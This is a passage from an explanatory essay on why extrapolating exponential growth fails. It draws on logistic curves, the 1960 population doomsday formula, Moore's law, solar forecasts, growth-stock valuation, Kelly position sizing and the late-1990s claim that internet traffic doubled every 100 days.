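Here x is the quantity, K is its ceiling and r is the growth rate when x is tiny. Dividing both sides by x gives the growth rate at any moment, which is r(1 − x/K). At 1% of the ceiling, the quantity grows at 99% of its original rate. At half the ceiling it grows at half the rate, and at 90% of the ceiling it grows at a tenth of the rate. The solution, for a quantity that starts at x(0), is

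x(t) = K / (1 + (K/x(0) − 1) × e^(−rt))

The table shows a quantity that starts at 1% of its ceiling and at first doubles every year, so r is ln 2, or 0.693. It compares this quantity with one that never slows and one whose ceiling is ten times higher.

| Years | No ceiling | Ceiling at 100x the start | Ceiling at 1,000x the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0x | 2.0x | 2.0x |
| 3 | 8.0x | 7.5x | 7.9x |
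| 5 | 32x | 24x | 31x |
| 7 | 128x | 56x | 114x |
| 10 | 1,024x | 91x | 506x |

After three years, the quantity with the lower ceiling has grown 7.5x instead of 8x, including 93% growth in the third year. It reaches half its ceiling after 6.6 years. After ten years it has grown 91x instead of 1,024x, and its yearly growth has fallen to 9%. An exponential curve fitted to the first three years would match those years very well, but its ten-year forecast would be 11 times too high.

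### Why early data cannot fix the ceiling

Forecasters who fit a logistic curve instead will struggle to estimate the ceiling from early data. In the table, the paths with ceilings of 100x and 1,000x differ by only 6% after three years. Yearly shocks in real data are often larger than that, as they were for transistor costs, so a ceiling estimated from three years of data would mostly reflect noise.

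Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, show that this problem applies to S-shaped curves in general. Early data contain a lot of information about the growth rate r and very little about the ceiling K, while data from after the midpoint contain more about K and less about r. In their most extreme example, a quantity grows at a constant rate until it reaches half its ceiling and only then begins to slow. Before that point, curves with different ceilings are identical, so even perfect measurements could not tell them apart. Something similar can happen with a new product if its enthusiasts behave differently from everyone else, because early sales come only from the enthusiasts.

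Epidemics are a good test of early estimates because researchers can compare them with the final count once the outbreak ends. *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation*, a study of Zika in Brazil, found that estimates of the outbreak's final size settled down only when the data ran slightly past the turning point. *Accurately summarizing an outbreak using epidemiological models takes time* reports that, in a simulated epidemic, the initial growth rate becomes clear quickly, but the height and timing of the peak become clear only as infections start to level off.

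This uncertainty affects people who predict an early levelling-off as much as people who predict none. Fitted logistic curves tend to underestimate growth. When Sandberg and colleagues refitted a curve repeatedly during a simulated outbreak, each fit put the turning point close to the date of the forecast, until the real turning point arrived. *Forecasting* (2020), a large review of forecasting methods, warns that fitting programs tend to flatten the curve as early and as low as their settings allow. It advises forecasters who get several plausible fits to prefer the one with the highest ceiling.

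For decades, oil forecasters wrongly predicted when world production would peak. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert correctly predicted that American production would peak around 1970. He also predicted that world production would peak between 1985 and 2000, but it didn't. Sandberg and colleagues collected many later predictions that world production would soon peak, but it kept rising. They also cite a July 2020 paper that predicted a total of 14.12 million COVID-19 infections worldwide. By September 2021 the number of cases was at least ten times as high.

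The Zika researchers got better results by using information beyond the case counts. Mosquitoes become scarce in Brazil from May, so the turning point probably had to come before then, and fixing it at a plausible date made the estimates of final size more stable. Sales forecasters can likewise estimate the ceiling separately, from the number of possible customers or how much money they have, instead of inferring it from the growth curve.

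### Testing a forecast against a ceiling

A ceiling test measures how many more times a quantity can double before it reaches a limit it cannot pass. If the quantity is now x and the limit is K, that number is log2(K/x). Multiplying it by the doubling time gives the longest the growth could continue at its current rate.

The chipmaker Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for a single quarter in November 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier. Four such quarters make $463 billion. World output is roughly $120 trillion a year, or 259 times as much. Eight doublings would multiply Nvidia's revenue by 256, so if it kept doubling every year, it would reach about today's world output by late 2034. Even if the world economy grew 5% a year, that would add only about half a doubling over the eight years. The comparison is loose, because revenue includes what a company pays its suppliers while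 world output counts each thing once, but adjusting for this would not make a second decade of doubling possible.

This test is therefore enough to reject a forecast of 2x a year for ten years, but it is much less decisive for 6x in ten years. Growing 6x would take Nvidia's annual sales to about $2.8 trillion, or 1.4% of world output if the world economy grows 5% a year before adjusting for inflation. Amazon, one of the largest companies by sales, took in roughly $700 billion in 2025, or 0.6% of world output. Growth of 6x would be extraordinary, but arithmetic alone doesn't rule it out.

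A tighter limit makes the test more useful but easier to dispute. Suppose buyers will never spend more than 2% of today's world output on the kind of products Nvidia sells. The ceiling is then $2.4 trillion, 2.4 doublings away, and growth on a logistic path would already be slowing noticeably. But the 2% is a guess about future customers, and a guess of 4% would allow another doubling. Only the loosest ceilings are nearly certain, and they rule out only the most extreme forecasts.

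### The world population forecast for November 2026

A population also has ceilings, but in 1960 the most famous forecast of its growth had none. Heinz von Foerster, a professor of electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, and two colleagues, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" in the journal *Science*. They fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population going back to the time of Christ:

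N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here t is the year. The exponent is almost 1, so the population is close to 179 billion divided by the number of years left, and it approaches infinity as that number approaches zero.

The formula reverses the logic of Verhulst's logistic equation, in which each additional person reduces the growth rate because people compete for limited resources. Von Foerster and colleagues argued that people also communicate and cooperate, so a bigger population may be better at overcoming nature. They made the growth rate rise in proportion to the population, which gives dN/dt = N²/C, where C is a constant. Under this equation, the population doubles each time the time left before it becomes infinite halves. The doubling time was about 30 years in 1960, and the formula implied five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025, according to *Good news! The world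 won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026).

Von Foerster's curve fitted the past well, with a typical miss of 7%, because population growth had been speeding up. Farming, medicine and industry let more people survive, and there were then more people to improve them further. In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, the physicist Yakovenko (2025) used newer data and found that a curve of this kind fits the years from 1700 to 2000, with the date at which it reaches infinity moved to 2030. Before 1700, growth followed a curve about a quarter as steep, contrary to von Foerster's assumption that one curve fitted all of human history. Yakovenko attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels.

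The formula also worked for a surprisingly long time after 1960. The actual figures here are the United Nations' mid-year estimates, in billions.

| Year | Formula | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 11 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 29 | 7.9 |
| 2026 | about 475 | 8.3 |

As late as 1987, the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby published an article in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The historian Alan MacEachern, in Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026), dates the forecast's failure to about 1993, halfway between the doomsday paper's publication and the date it predicted.

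The growth rate fell below the formula long before the total did. By 1980 the formula required the population to grow 2.1% a year, but it was growing about 1.8% a year, and the rate had been falling since the late 1960s. The total still looked right because the population had grown faster than the formula required during the 1960s, and the resulting lead lasted until the 1990s. Someone checking an extrapolation can learn more from the latest growth rate than from the level, because the level also includes growth from earlier years.

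Population growth slowed because women had fewer children, not because of famine or lack of space. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says of the forecaster, "He didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children." Women had about five children on average in the early 1960s. That average had fallen to 3.3 by 1990 and is now 2.3, according to the research institute IISD's summary of the UN's 2024 projections. *World population* (Statistics Times, 2026) uses the same projections to put the population at 8.30 billion on July 1, 2026, growing 0.83% a year. At that rate, it would take 84 years to double.

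Von Foerster would not have been very surprised. The exact day was a joke, because November 13 was his birthday, and the fitted date had a margin of 5.5 years either way. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, recalls discussing the paper with him and says that he wanted people to act on population growth before scarce resources forced them to. Von Foerster's paper estimated that the birth rate would have to fall by about half to hold the population steady. It has since fallen roughly that much, but the population is still growing, partly because people live longer and partly because the large generations born earlier are having children.

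Forecasters have also struggled to find the real ceiling. Yakovenko replaced the infinity with a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030. By UN figures, which run slightly higher than the World Bank data Yakovenko used, the world reached that number in 2025. The UN expects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, while a paper published in August 2026 by Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick forecasts 9.0 billion in 2056, according to Red Star News (红星新闻, 2026). These two competent forecasts put the peak about 30 years apart, even though researchers have measured population for decades and its growth is plainly slowing.

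### How Moore's law kept going

Some growth continues long after people predict it will end. Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, had 2,300 transistors, and Nvidia's H100 chip of 2022 had 80 billion. That is 25 doublings in 51 years, almost exactly the rate of one every two years that Moore predicted in 1975. About six of the doublings came from making the chip's area 68 times larger, and the other 19 came from packing transistors more tightly.

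No single method could have kept transistors shrinking. Chipmakers print circuits with light, and the wavelength limits how fine the pattern can be, so they moved to shorter and shorter wavelengths and in 2019 began mass production with extreme ultraviolet light. Very small flat transistors leak too much current, so in 2011 Intel announced one with a raised fin that controls the current better. Each method had its own S-curve, and the next one was usually ready before the last had flattened. Together, the curves looked like one long exponential, and some forecasters expect the same pattern in the revenue of AI companies.

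Processor clock speeds, the number of steps a chip can perform each second, also rose exponentially for decades, but no new technology took over when they stalled. They stopped at 3 to 4 gigahertz around 2005 because faster chips became too hot. Around 2000, Intel had been expecting 10 gigahertz. An engineer looking at the two charts in 2000 would have seen equally convincing straight lines and needed to know about heat to tell which trend was about to slow.

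The trend in transistor numbers also took more and more effort to maintain. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues estimated that doubling the density of a chip took 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. The industry could hire these extra researchers because its sales were growing too. To judge whether such a trend will last, a forecaster therefore has to ask whether the money and people behind it can keep growing, which the chart of transistor numbers does not show.

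### Why the solar forecasts were too low

Unlike von Foerster, official forecasters of solar power underestimated growth. In 2009 the International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy policy, expected solar capacity to rise from 23 gigawatts to 244 by 2030, according to a 2024 article in The Economist. The world passed 244 gigawatts in 2016 and had about 2,200 by the end of 2024, nine times the 2030 forecast.

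For years, the agency's scenarios assumed that annual solar installations would stay about flat. The scenarios came out too low year after year as governments kept adding policies and manufacturers kept cutting costs. The agency says they show where existing policies lead and are not predictions, which is a fair defence of any one report, but a forecaster could have noticed the repeated error and corrected for it.

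Naive extrapolation would also have failed, but by overestimating growth. Solar capacity grew from about 4 gigawatts in 2004 to 180 in 2014, a multiplier of 45x. Repeating that multiplier would have given about 8,100 gigawatts in 2024, but the actual multiplier for the second decade was about 12x, or 28% a year. Solar is one of the best examples of lasting growth, and its multiplier still fell by almost three-quarters from one decade to the next. Its cost fell much more steadily, which is why statistical forecasts of technology costs work as well as they do.

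Solar could grow 12x in a third decade only if storage gets much cheaper, or if electricity replaces a lot of the oil and gas that people now burn in cars, furnaces and factories. Solar supplied about 7% of the world's electricity in 2024, so 12 times as much would be 84% of that year's total.

### What the lasting trends had in common

Solar panels and chips are small, standardized products that factories make in enormous numbers, so manufacturers get constant practice and can test an improvement within months. A nuclear plant takes years to build and is often different from the last one, which may help explain why nuclear costs did not fall the same way.

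Lower prices also kept raising the ceiling. Solar cells first made sense on satellites, where buyers would accept almost any price, then in remote places without a power line, then on subsidized roofs, and finally in large plants competing with coal and gas. Each market was much bigger than the one before, and opened because serving the previous one had brought costs down. Chips moved in the same way from military equipment to office computers to phones. In the logistic equation, K was rising along with x, so 1 − x/K stayed close to 1 for a long time. Anyone who took the current market as the ceiling would have predicted a levelling-off too early.

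Solar power also had plenty of room to improve before reaching physical limits, though how much depends on the measure. An ordinary silicon solar cell can turn at most about 29% of sunlight into electricity, and good commercial panels already convert about 22%, so efficiency can improve by at most about 1.3x. Most of the fall in cost had to come from cheaper materials and bigger factories, where the limits are further away.

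Finally, neither trend depended on one company. The competition that slows a single company's growth also keeps an industry's costs falling, because a manufacturer that stops improving loses its customers to one that hasn't. Q-Cells of Germany, the largest maker of solar cells in 2008, filed for insolvency in 2012, and the main Chinese subsidiary of Suntech, the largest maker of solar panels in 2011, went bankrupt in 2013. Solar capacity has grown more than 15-fold since then, but an investor who correctly predicted that growth could still have lost nearly everything by investing in either company.

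## How does a mistaken multiplier become an oversized bet?

To turn a growth forecast into a bet, an investor must also decide what price the growth justifies and how much money to put in at that price. Each decision can magnify an error in the growth rate.

### From growth rate to price

In the example from Chan and colleagues, where a share's price falls from 100 times earnings to 20 times in ten years, the buyer needs earnings growth of 29.2% a year to make 10% a year. For any other growth rate g, the yearly return R comes from

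(1 + R)^10 = (20 / 100) × (1 + g)^10

The table applies this to growth rates that companies achieved over ten years.

| Earnings growth a year | Rank among companies | Earnings after ten years | $100 of shares becomes | Return a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.7% | Median | 2.5x | $50 | −6.6% |
| 14.7% | Top quarter | 3.9x | $79 | −2.4% |
| 19.6% | Just outside the top tenth | 6x | $120 | 1.8% |
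| 29.2% | Top twentieth | 13x | $259 | 10% |

An investor needs earnings to grow 5x, or 17.5% a year, just to get the money back. An investor who correctly forecasts 6x growth makes 1.8% a year, less than the 4% average annual rise in consumer prices in the data.

The ranks overstate how likely fast growth is, because they cover only companies that survived and were profitable at the start. They overstate it even more for big companies. Among companies in the top fifth by market value, earnings growth of 23.8% a year was enough to reach the top 2%, so hardly any of them could have justified a price of 100 times earnings.

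Such a price is still easy to justify on paper, and the finance professor David Durand explained why in *Growth Stocks and the Petersburg Paradox* (1957). The paradox concerns a game in which a player tosses a coin until it lands heads. The player wins $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. Each possible ending adds $1 to the expected payoff (half of $2, a quarter of $4, an eighth of $8), and there are infinitely many endings, so the expected payoff is infinite. Yet most people would pay only a few dollars to play.

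Durand changed the game to match a growing company, and Eisdorfer and Giaccotto (2014), in *The St. Petersburg Paradox and Capital Asset Pricing*, set out the steps. The player now receives a payment after every tail, starting at D and growing at a rate g, until the first head ends the game. The chance of a head is r / (1 + r), which leaves 1 / (1 + r) for a tail. Payment number t arrives only after t tails in a row, so its expected value is

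D × (1 + g)^(t − 1) / (1 + r)^t

If the next dividend is D and dividends grow at rate g forever, the Gordon formula values them today at D / (r − g) for an investor who requires a return of r, as long as g is less than r. If g equals or exceeds r, the value is infinite.

Suppose the next dividend is $1 and investors require a return of 10% a year. The share is worth $20 if they expect dividends to grow 5% a year forever, $50 at 8%, $100 at 9% and $1,000 at 9.9%. At 9%, about 63% of the value comes from dividends more than 50 years away, and nobody can forecast growth that far ahead to within a percentage point. Durand concluded that the growth-stock problem "offers no great hope of a satisfactory solution" (quoted in Graham, 1957).

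*The St. Petersburg paradox and the crash of high-tech stocks in 2000* (Székely and Richards, 2004) concludes that investors could have avoided the boom and the crash by applying Durand's argument. That seems too strong. The argument shows that a stock's price depends on a growth rate nobody knows, but it doesn't supply the right rate. An investor who refused to pay for any growth would have missed Amazon.

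Eisdorfer and Giaccotto offer a partial solution, a model in which each year's growth moves part of the way back toward a long-run rate. Suppose that rate is 5% and 30% of any excess carries over to the next year. A company that has just grown 50% would have 13.5 points of extra growth next year, 4 points the year after and about 1 point the year after that. This extra growth makes the company's shares worth about a fifth more than if it had been growing at 5%. Raising the long-run rate from 5% to 6% would add a quarter, if investors require a 10% return. One extra point of permanent growth therefore matters more than 45 extra points this year, so the expensive mistake is to treat this year's rate as the long-run one.

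### From expected return to position size

The Kelly rule, which John Kelly of Bell Labs published in 1956, gives the position size that makes wealth grow fastest in the long run. Let μ be an asset's expected yearly return, s the return on a safe asset, σ the asset's volatility (the standard deviation of its yearly returns) and f the share of wealth that the investor puts into it. Wealth then typically grows at a yearly rate of

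G = s + f × (μ − s) − f² × σ² / 2

The middle term is the reward for taking the risk. The last term is the cost of fluctuations, which exists because a 50% loss takes a 100% gain to repair. Doubling the position doubles the reward but quadruples the cost, so beyond some point a bigger position makes wealth grow more slowly. The best size is

f* = (μ − s) / σ²

Suppose an asset has 30% volatility and the safe rate is 4%. The formula uses continuously compounded rates, so an investor who expects 6x in ten years should set μ at ln 6 / 10, or 17.9%. That gives f* = 0.139 / 0.09, or 1.55, so the investor borrows 55 cents for every dollar of their own and invests the full $1.55 in the asset. If the right expectation was 2.5x, close to what the regression rule gave for a company that had grown 19.6% a year, then μ is 9.2% and the right position is 0.57.

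This table shows how much wealth typically multiplies in ten years, meaning the median outcome, for different position sizes.

| Share of wealth in the asset | If 2.5x is the right expectation | If 6x is the right expectation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.49x | 1.49x |
| 0.57 | 1.73x | 2.86x |
| 0.77 | 1.70x | 3.34x |
| 1.00 | 1.59x | 3.83x |
| 1.55 | 1.13x | 4.38x |

The investor who borrowed to bet on a 6x multiplier grows their wealth by 1.2% a year if the true multiplier is 2.5x, while the safe asset returns 4%. The asset was still a good investment, with an expected return more than twice the safe rate, and a smaller holding would have comfortably beaten the safe asset.

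The growth formula is a parabola in f, so a position twice the best size grows no faster than the safe asset, and any larger one grows more slowly. In this example, the investor who holds 1.55 falls behind the safe asset if the right expectation is below about 3x. Holding half as much, 0.77, would mean giving up some growth if they are right about 6x and almost none if the right expectation is 2.5x, which is why many gamblers and fund managers who use the rule bet only half of what it recommends.

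The formula assumes that the investor can borrow at the safe rate, keep adjusting the position and never face a sudden jump in price, but real conditions are harsher. An investor with 1.55 times their wealth in the asset would lose everything if its price fell 65% overnight. Few people calculate a Kelly position, but anyone who buys more because they expect a higher return is following the same logic. Borrowing money or concentrating their portfolio exposes them to the same damage.

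Investors often make the error larger by using the company's growth as the share's expected return. In the price-earnings example, a buyer who correctly forecast 6x growth in earnings could expect only 1.8% a year from the share. That is below the safe rate of 4%, so the right position is zero, but an investor who treats the earnings growth as the share's return takes a position of 1.55.

### Average and typical outcomes

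The 6x in the Kelly example is an average over all possible outcomes, and a few very large gains pull it up. Someone with all their wealth in that asset has a median multiplier of 3.8x and only about a 32% chance of reaching 6x. *Long-Horizon Stock Returns Are Positively Skewed* shows that compounding alone creates this gap between the average and the median, and that the gap widens with volatility. *The Misuse of Expected Returns* (Hughson, Stutzer and Yung, 2006) recommends estimating the median instead of the average to forecast the typical result.

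Compounding the average of past yearly returns makes the forecast even higher. If a share rises 60% one year and falls 40% the next, its average return is 10% a year, but its owner has lost 4%. A share that grew 6x in ten years with 30% volatility had a compound rate of 19.6% a year but an average yearly return of about 25%. An investor who compounds 25% for ten years forecasts 9.4x growth instead of 6x.

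Textbooks often recommend compounding the average return, and it does give the correct expected value when the forecaster knows the true average. Jacquier, Kane and Marcus (2002), in *Geometric or Arithmetic Mean*, showed what goes wrong when the forecaster has to estimate it. Suppose the true rate is 10% and the volatility 20%. An estimate from 30 years of returns will typically be off by about 3.65 points. If it is too high by that much, the ten-year forecast for $1 rises from $3.30 to $4.80. If it is too low by the same amount, the forecast falls only to $2.30. The overestimates are bigger than the underestimates, so forecasts are too high on average even when the estimated rate isn't. With T years of data and a horizon of H years, the average forecast is too high by a factor of

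e^(σ² × H² / (2T))

With 30% volatility and a 30-year record, compounding the average return makes ten-year forecasts 16% too high on average and 40-year forecasts 11 times as high as they should be. To remove this bias, Jacquier and colleagues use a weighted average of the compound rate and the average return. The weight on the compound rate is the forecast horizon divided by the length of the record. For the Nikkei, using data from 1950 to 2001, the average return gives a 40-year forecast of 108x, and the corrected rate gives 44x.

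When the record is as long as the forecast horizon, the unbiased forecast puts all its weight on the compound rate, so the forecast multiplier for the next ten years equals the multiplier of the last ten. This supports extrapolating the multiplier if the process behind the returns never changes and the record is a fair sample of it. Investors rarely start from a fair sample, because a 6x record is usually what drew them to the share.

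### Choosing the most promising forecast

An investor who compares many forecasts and buys the investment with the highest one will usually be disappointed, even if each forecast is unbiased. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this problem. In its simplest example, three options all have a true value of zero, and an analyst estimates each with a random error whose standard deviation is 1. The estimates are right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so an investor who picks that option gets, on average, 0.85 less than expected.

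When one option really is better, the analyst often picks it for good reason, so the disappointment shrinks, though less than first reported. The *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives an expected disappointment of 0.54 (originally 0.22) for options whose true values are one unit apart, even though the analyst picks the right option 73% of the time.

An investor who picks the company with the highest growth forecast tends to overestimate its growth. Suppose an investor studies 20 companies whose true growth over the next decade averages 8% a year, with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the forecasts have errors with a standard deviation of 5 points. On average, the highest forecast will be about 18.9% a year, or 5.6x in ten years, but that company will grow about 10.9% a year, or 2.8x. The investor has found a better company than average but overestimated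 its ten-year multiple by a factor of two.

Smith and Winkler recommend pulling every estimate toward the group average before choosing, which they call "disciplined skepticism". The size of the adjustment depends on how much of the spread in forecasts reflects real differences. Here that share is 3² / (3² + 5²), or 26%, so a forecast 10.9 points above the average should come down to 2.9 points above it. This is the same regression rule, with forecast quality in place of the persistence of growth. The method requires a reasonable estimate of the size of forecast errors, which investors tend to underestimate.

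The curse gets worse as an investor considers more shares. Someone who screens 2,000 shares for the best growth story will overestimate the chosen company's growth by more than someone who screens 20. An investor who then sizes positions by the Kelly rule, or by enthusiasm, will put the most money into the share whose growth they have overestimated most.

### Funds that arrive after the rise

Fund companies do some of this selecting on investors' behalf. Exchange-traded funds, or ETFs, are baskets of investments that trade like a single share. The first ones tracked broad indexes, and many later ones followed a fashionable theme. Ben-David, Franzoni and colleagues (2023), in *Competition for Attention in the ETF Space*, found that specialized ETFs lose about 30% in their first five years, after adjusting for risk, and that high fees do not explain the loss. The shares they held were already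 overpriced at launch, which fits the idea that providers create funds for investors who expect recent gains to continue.

Many investors then buy even later than the fund does. According to Funds Europe's *Poor market timing sees investors lose money in thematic funds*, Morningstar calculated that thematic funds returned 7.3% a year in the five years to June 2023, but their investors earned 2.4% a year. The figures differ because a fund's published return ignores how much money investors had in the fund at each point, whereas an investor return gives more weight to periods when they had more. Someone who put in $100 at the start and left it alone had $142 after five years, but at the rate investors earned on average, it would have grown to $113. ThinkAdvisor (2023) reported a gap of only 0.5 percentage points a year for other funds.

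Ptak's *Mind the Gap 2026*, Morningstar's yearly study, found that American funds returned 9.9% a year in the decade to the end of 2025, while their investors earned 8.7%, a gap of 1.2 points. The gap was 0.4 points for American stock funds and 2.1 for the most volatile fifth of all funds. It was much wider for newer and more exciting products. Investors in the first bitcoin ETFs earned about 22% a year from January 2024 to the end of 2025, nearly 14 points less than the funds. An ETF that doubles the daily moves of shares in Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, gained 47.6% a year over three years, while the average dollar in it lost more than 38% a year.

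But Morningstar's gap is a poor measure of bad judgment. A person who invests part of every paycheck has the most money in the fund toward the end, so if returns are better at the beginning, a gap opens even though the investor made no mistake. Ptak makes this point too. In *Bad Timing Does Not Cost Investors 15% of Their Funds' Returns*, Fulkerson, Jordan and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the sample from Morningstar's 2025 study, which had also found a gap of 1.2 points, and calculated that poor timing cost investors only 0.10 points a year.

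So the ordinary fund investor probably loses little to timing. The evidence of harm is stronger for narrow and volatile products, though the 4.9-point thematic gap can't be attributed entirely to bad timing either, since Morningstar measures it in a similar way. This dispute doesn't affect the finding by Ben-David and colleagues, which concerns the funds' returns, not their customers' timing. Ptak's study also leaves out funds that opened after January 2016, apart from a separate look at a few new types, so its overall figure misses most of the recent launches.

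Chasing themes can sometimes work. Morningstar's *Thematic Investing* (2026) found that themes seldom stay ahead for long, but that regularly moving money into recent winners earned better risk-adjusted returns than holding the same themes throughout. That strategy depends on selling again soon and involves a lot of trading, so it is a different bet from buying last year's winner and holding it for a decade.

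### When a high price may be fair

The finance professors Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi argue in *Was There a Nasdaq Bubble in the Late 1990s?* (2006) that high prices for growing companies need not be mistakes. They start from the same curve that troubled Durand, in which a share's value rises faster and faster as expected growth rises. Uncertainty about growth therefore increases the share's value.

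With the same $1 dividend and 10% required return, a share is worth $25 if investors know that growth will be 6%. If growth is equally likely to be 3% or 9%, it still averages 6%, but the share is worth either $14 or $100, which average $57. Investors who pay $57 are not making a mistake, but half the time they will later learn that growth is 3%, and the price will fall by 75%. A crash after a boom is therefore weak evidence that the buyers were foolish.

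Pástor and Veronesi calculated how much uncertainty about future profits would justify Nasdaq share prices at their March 2000 peak, and found the amount high but plausible. The same uncertainty could explain why those prices were so volatile. Uncertainty also raises share values in Eisdorfer and Giaccotto's model, because random variation in growth increases the expected size of distant dividends.

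If a few spectacular companies can justify the price of a whole group, a fair test has to use average growth rather than the medians in the price-earnings table. Based on the percentiles Chan and colleagues report, earnings grew very roughly 4x in ten years on average, compared with 2.5x for the median company. That is still far short of the 13x that a price of 100 times earnings requires. Companies at such prices would need to grow much faster than average, and Chan and colleagues found that price ratios did little to distinguish companies that later grew quickly from those that didn't.

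For decades, analysts' forecasts for the most promising companies were too high, and those companies' shares returned less than unpopular ones. Uncertainty about growth doesn't explain errors that keep going in the same direction, so these errors are better evidence of mistaken growth expectations than falling prices are.

Chan, Karceski and Lakonishok ran a related test near the peak of the technology boom in *New Paradigm or Same Old Hype in Equity Investing?* (2000). Large growth stocks had returned 28.3% a year from 1994 to 1998, against 11.3% for small growth stocks. If good news about profits had caused the gap, the large companies' sales and earnings should have pulled ahead too. Chan and colleagues concluded that investors' overexcitement explained the gap better, though they admitted that the profits might still arrive later. Large value stocks then beat large growth stocks every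 year from 2000 to 2006. This was a single episode, but they published their conclusion before most of those returns came in.

Evidence from whole industries gives more support to Pástor and Veronesi. In the study by Greenwood and colleagues, the 40 American industries whose stocks doubled in two years then matched the market on average, though some crashed and others soared. Fair prices under great uncertainty would produce roughly that pattern. The case for systematic overpricing is strongest for individual companies with very high growth forecasts and for themed funds at launch, where investors lose on average and not only in the worst cases.

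Even at a fair price, a buyer has no reason to take a large position, because they can expect only the return that investors require. If that return is 10% a year, with 30% volatility and a 4% safe rate, the Kelly position is about 61% of the buyer's wealth. If uncertainty about growth doubles the volatility to 60%, the Kelly position falls to 15%.

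## What happened when industries built for growth that did not arrive?

An investor who changes their mind about a growth rate can usually sell the shares the same day, but a company that has laid a cable or half-built a power plant for customers who never arrive can sell it only for a fraction of its cost, if at all. American electric utilities faced this problem around 1980, and telecommunications carriers faced it 20 years later.

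### Internet traffic "doubling every 100 days"

*The Emerging Digital Economy* (Margherio, Henry and colleagues, 1998), a report the US Commerce Department published in April 1998, stated that internet traffic "has been doubling every 100 days." At that rate, traffic would grow about 12.5x a year, or 310,000x in five years. It was actually growing about 2x a year, or 32x in five years.

The claim that internet traffic doubled every 100 days had been roughly true in 1995 and 1996. The US National Science Foundation, which funded the main American internet network until the end of 1994, measured about 16 terabytes of traffic a month by then. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician at the phone company AT&T, estimated 1,500 terabytes a month for December 1996. Traffic had therefore doubled about every 112 days, as web browsers and flat-rate pricing brought in the general public. But Odlyzko found in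 *Internet growth* that from 1997 traffic went back to doubling about once a year, as it had in the early 1990s. The 100-day figure was more than a year out of date when the Commerce Department printed it.

The middle column here gives estimates from Odlyzko's slides, *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth*.

| December | American internet traffic, terabytes a month | Traffic if it had doubled every 100 days since 1996 |
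|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 1997 | 2,500 to 4,000 | 19,000 |
| 1998 | 5,000 to 8,000 | 240,000 |
| 2000 | 20,000 to 35,000 | 37 million |
| 2001 | 40,000 to 70,000 | 470 million |

The ranges are wide because carriers kept their traffic secret, but no plausible error could close a gap of about 10,000 times.

A ceiling test would also have shown that the claim was false. Odlyzko calculated that if traffic had doubled every three months from the end of 1994, it would have multiplied by almost 17 million by the end of 2000. Even with 500 million users, a generous estimate, each would have had to average 1.5 million bits per second around the clock. Most people had modems that could send at most 28,000 bits per second, and used them for less than an hour a day.

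### How one company's figure became a government statistic

The claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days came from UUNET, one of the largest internet carriers and a subsidiary of the phone company WorldCom. An industry association traced it to a WorldCom press release of February 1997, according to Laser Focus World. Later that year, the software company Inktomi published a white paper crediting the estimate to Mike O'Dell, UUNET's chief scientist. The Commerce Department's report cited UUNET on page 8 but stated the claim as fact on page 2. The Associated Press then reported it with the attribution "the government said."

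Dreazen (2002) reported in *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut* that WorldCom was the only source behind the Commerce Department's and the Federal Communications Commission's statements of the claim. By 2000, though, the claim seemed to have many sources. Reed Hundt, a former chairman of the Commission, repeated it in a book, and James Crowe, the head of the fiber company Level 3, told financial analysts that it proved the country would run short of fiber.

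WorldCom later said the figure had referred to the capacity of UUNET's own network, meaning how much data its lines could carry. In 2010 Odlyzko told a mailing list of network engineers that this was mostly what O'Dell and John Sidgmore, another WorldCom executive, had been talking about between 1997 and 2001. Sidgmore had even said in 1998 that UUNET was winning business from rivals, whose growth was slower. When a well-known engineer, Bob Lucky, asked at the same event about the growth of traffic, Sidgmore answered about capacity, and neither seems to have noticed. (Another engineer on the mailing list remembered the figure as describing UUNET's traffic, measured over a short period.)

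Capacity is a poor stand-in for traffic because it often grows faster. Carriers keep their lines mostly idle so that data gets through quickly, and they add capacity when prices fall. On the Swiss academic network's link to the United States, one of the few with a good public record, capacity grew 165% a year from 1996 to early 2001, while traffic grew 88%. Jack Grubman, a stock analyst, wrote in 1998 that "no matter how much bandwidth is available, it will get used." Carriers could have checked this popular belief against the Swiss record. When the network tripled the capacity of its congested link in late 1998, traffic spurted briefly and then went back to its usual rate.

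Few of the people who knew the growth claim was false spoke up. Hecht explains in *Telecommunications Bubble Pumps Up the Optical Fiber Communications Conference* that carriers treated their traffic data as trade secrets after the breakup of AT&T's monopoly in 1984, so nobody could see the total. Experienced engineers could tell from the data they exchanged with UUNET that the claim was wrong, but Odlyzko found that some kept quiet out of loyalty to a small profession. The carrier Genuity worried that if it reported slower growth, people would think it was losing customers.

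At the end of 2000, Odlyzko persuaded managers of AT&T's internet business, who had been telling customers that internet traffic grew 10x a year, that the real figure was 2x. AT&T's own internet traffic was growing about 4x a year, so its market share was doubling each year. Many of the managers were disappointed anyway, because claiming to be falling behind helped them get money from head office.

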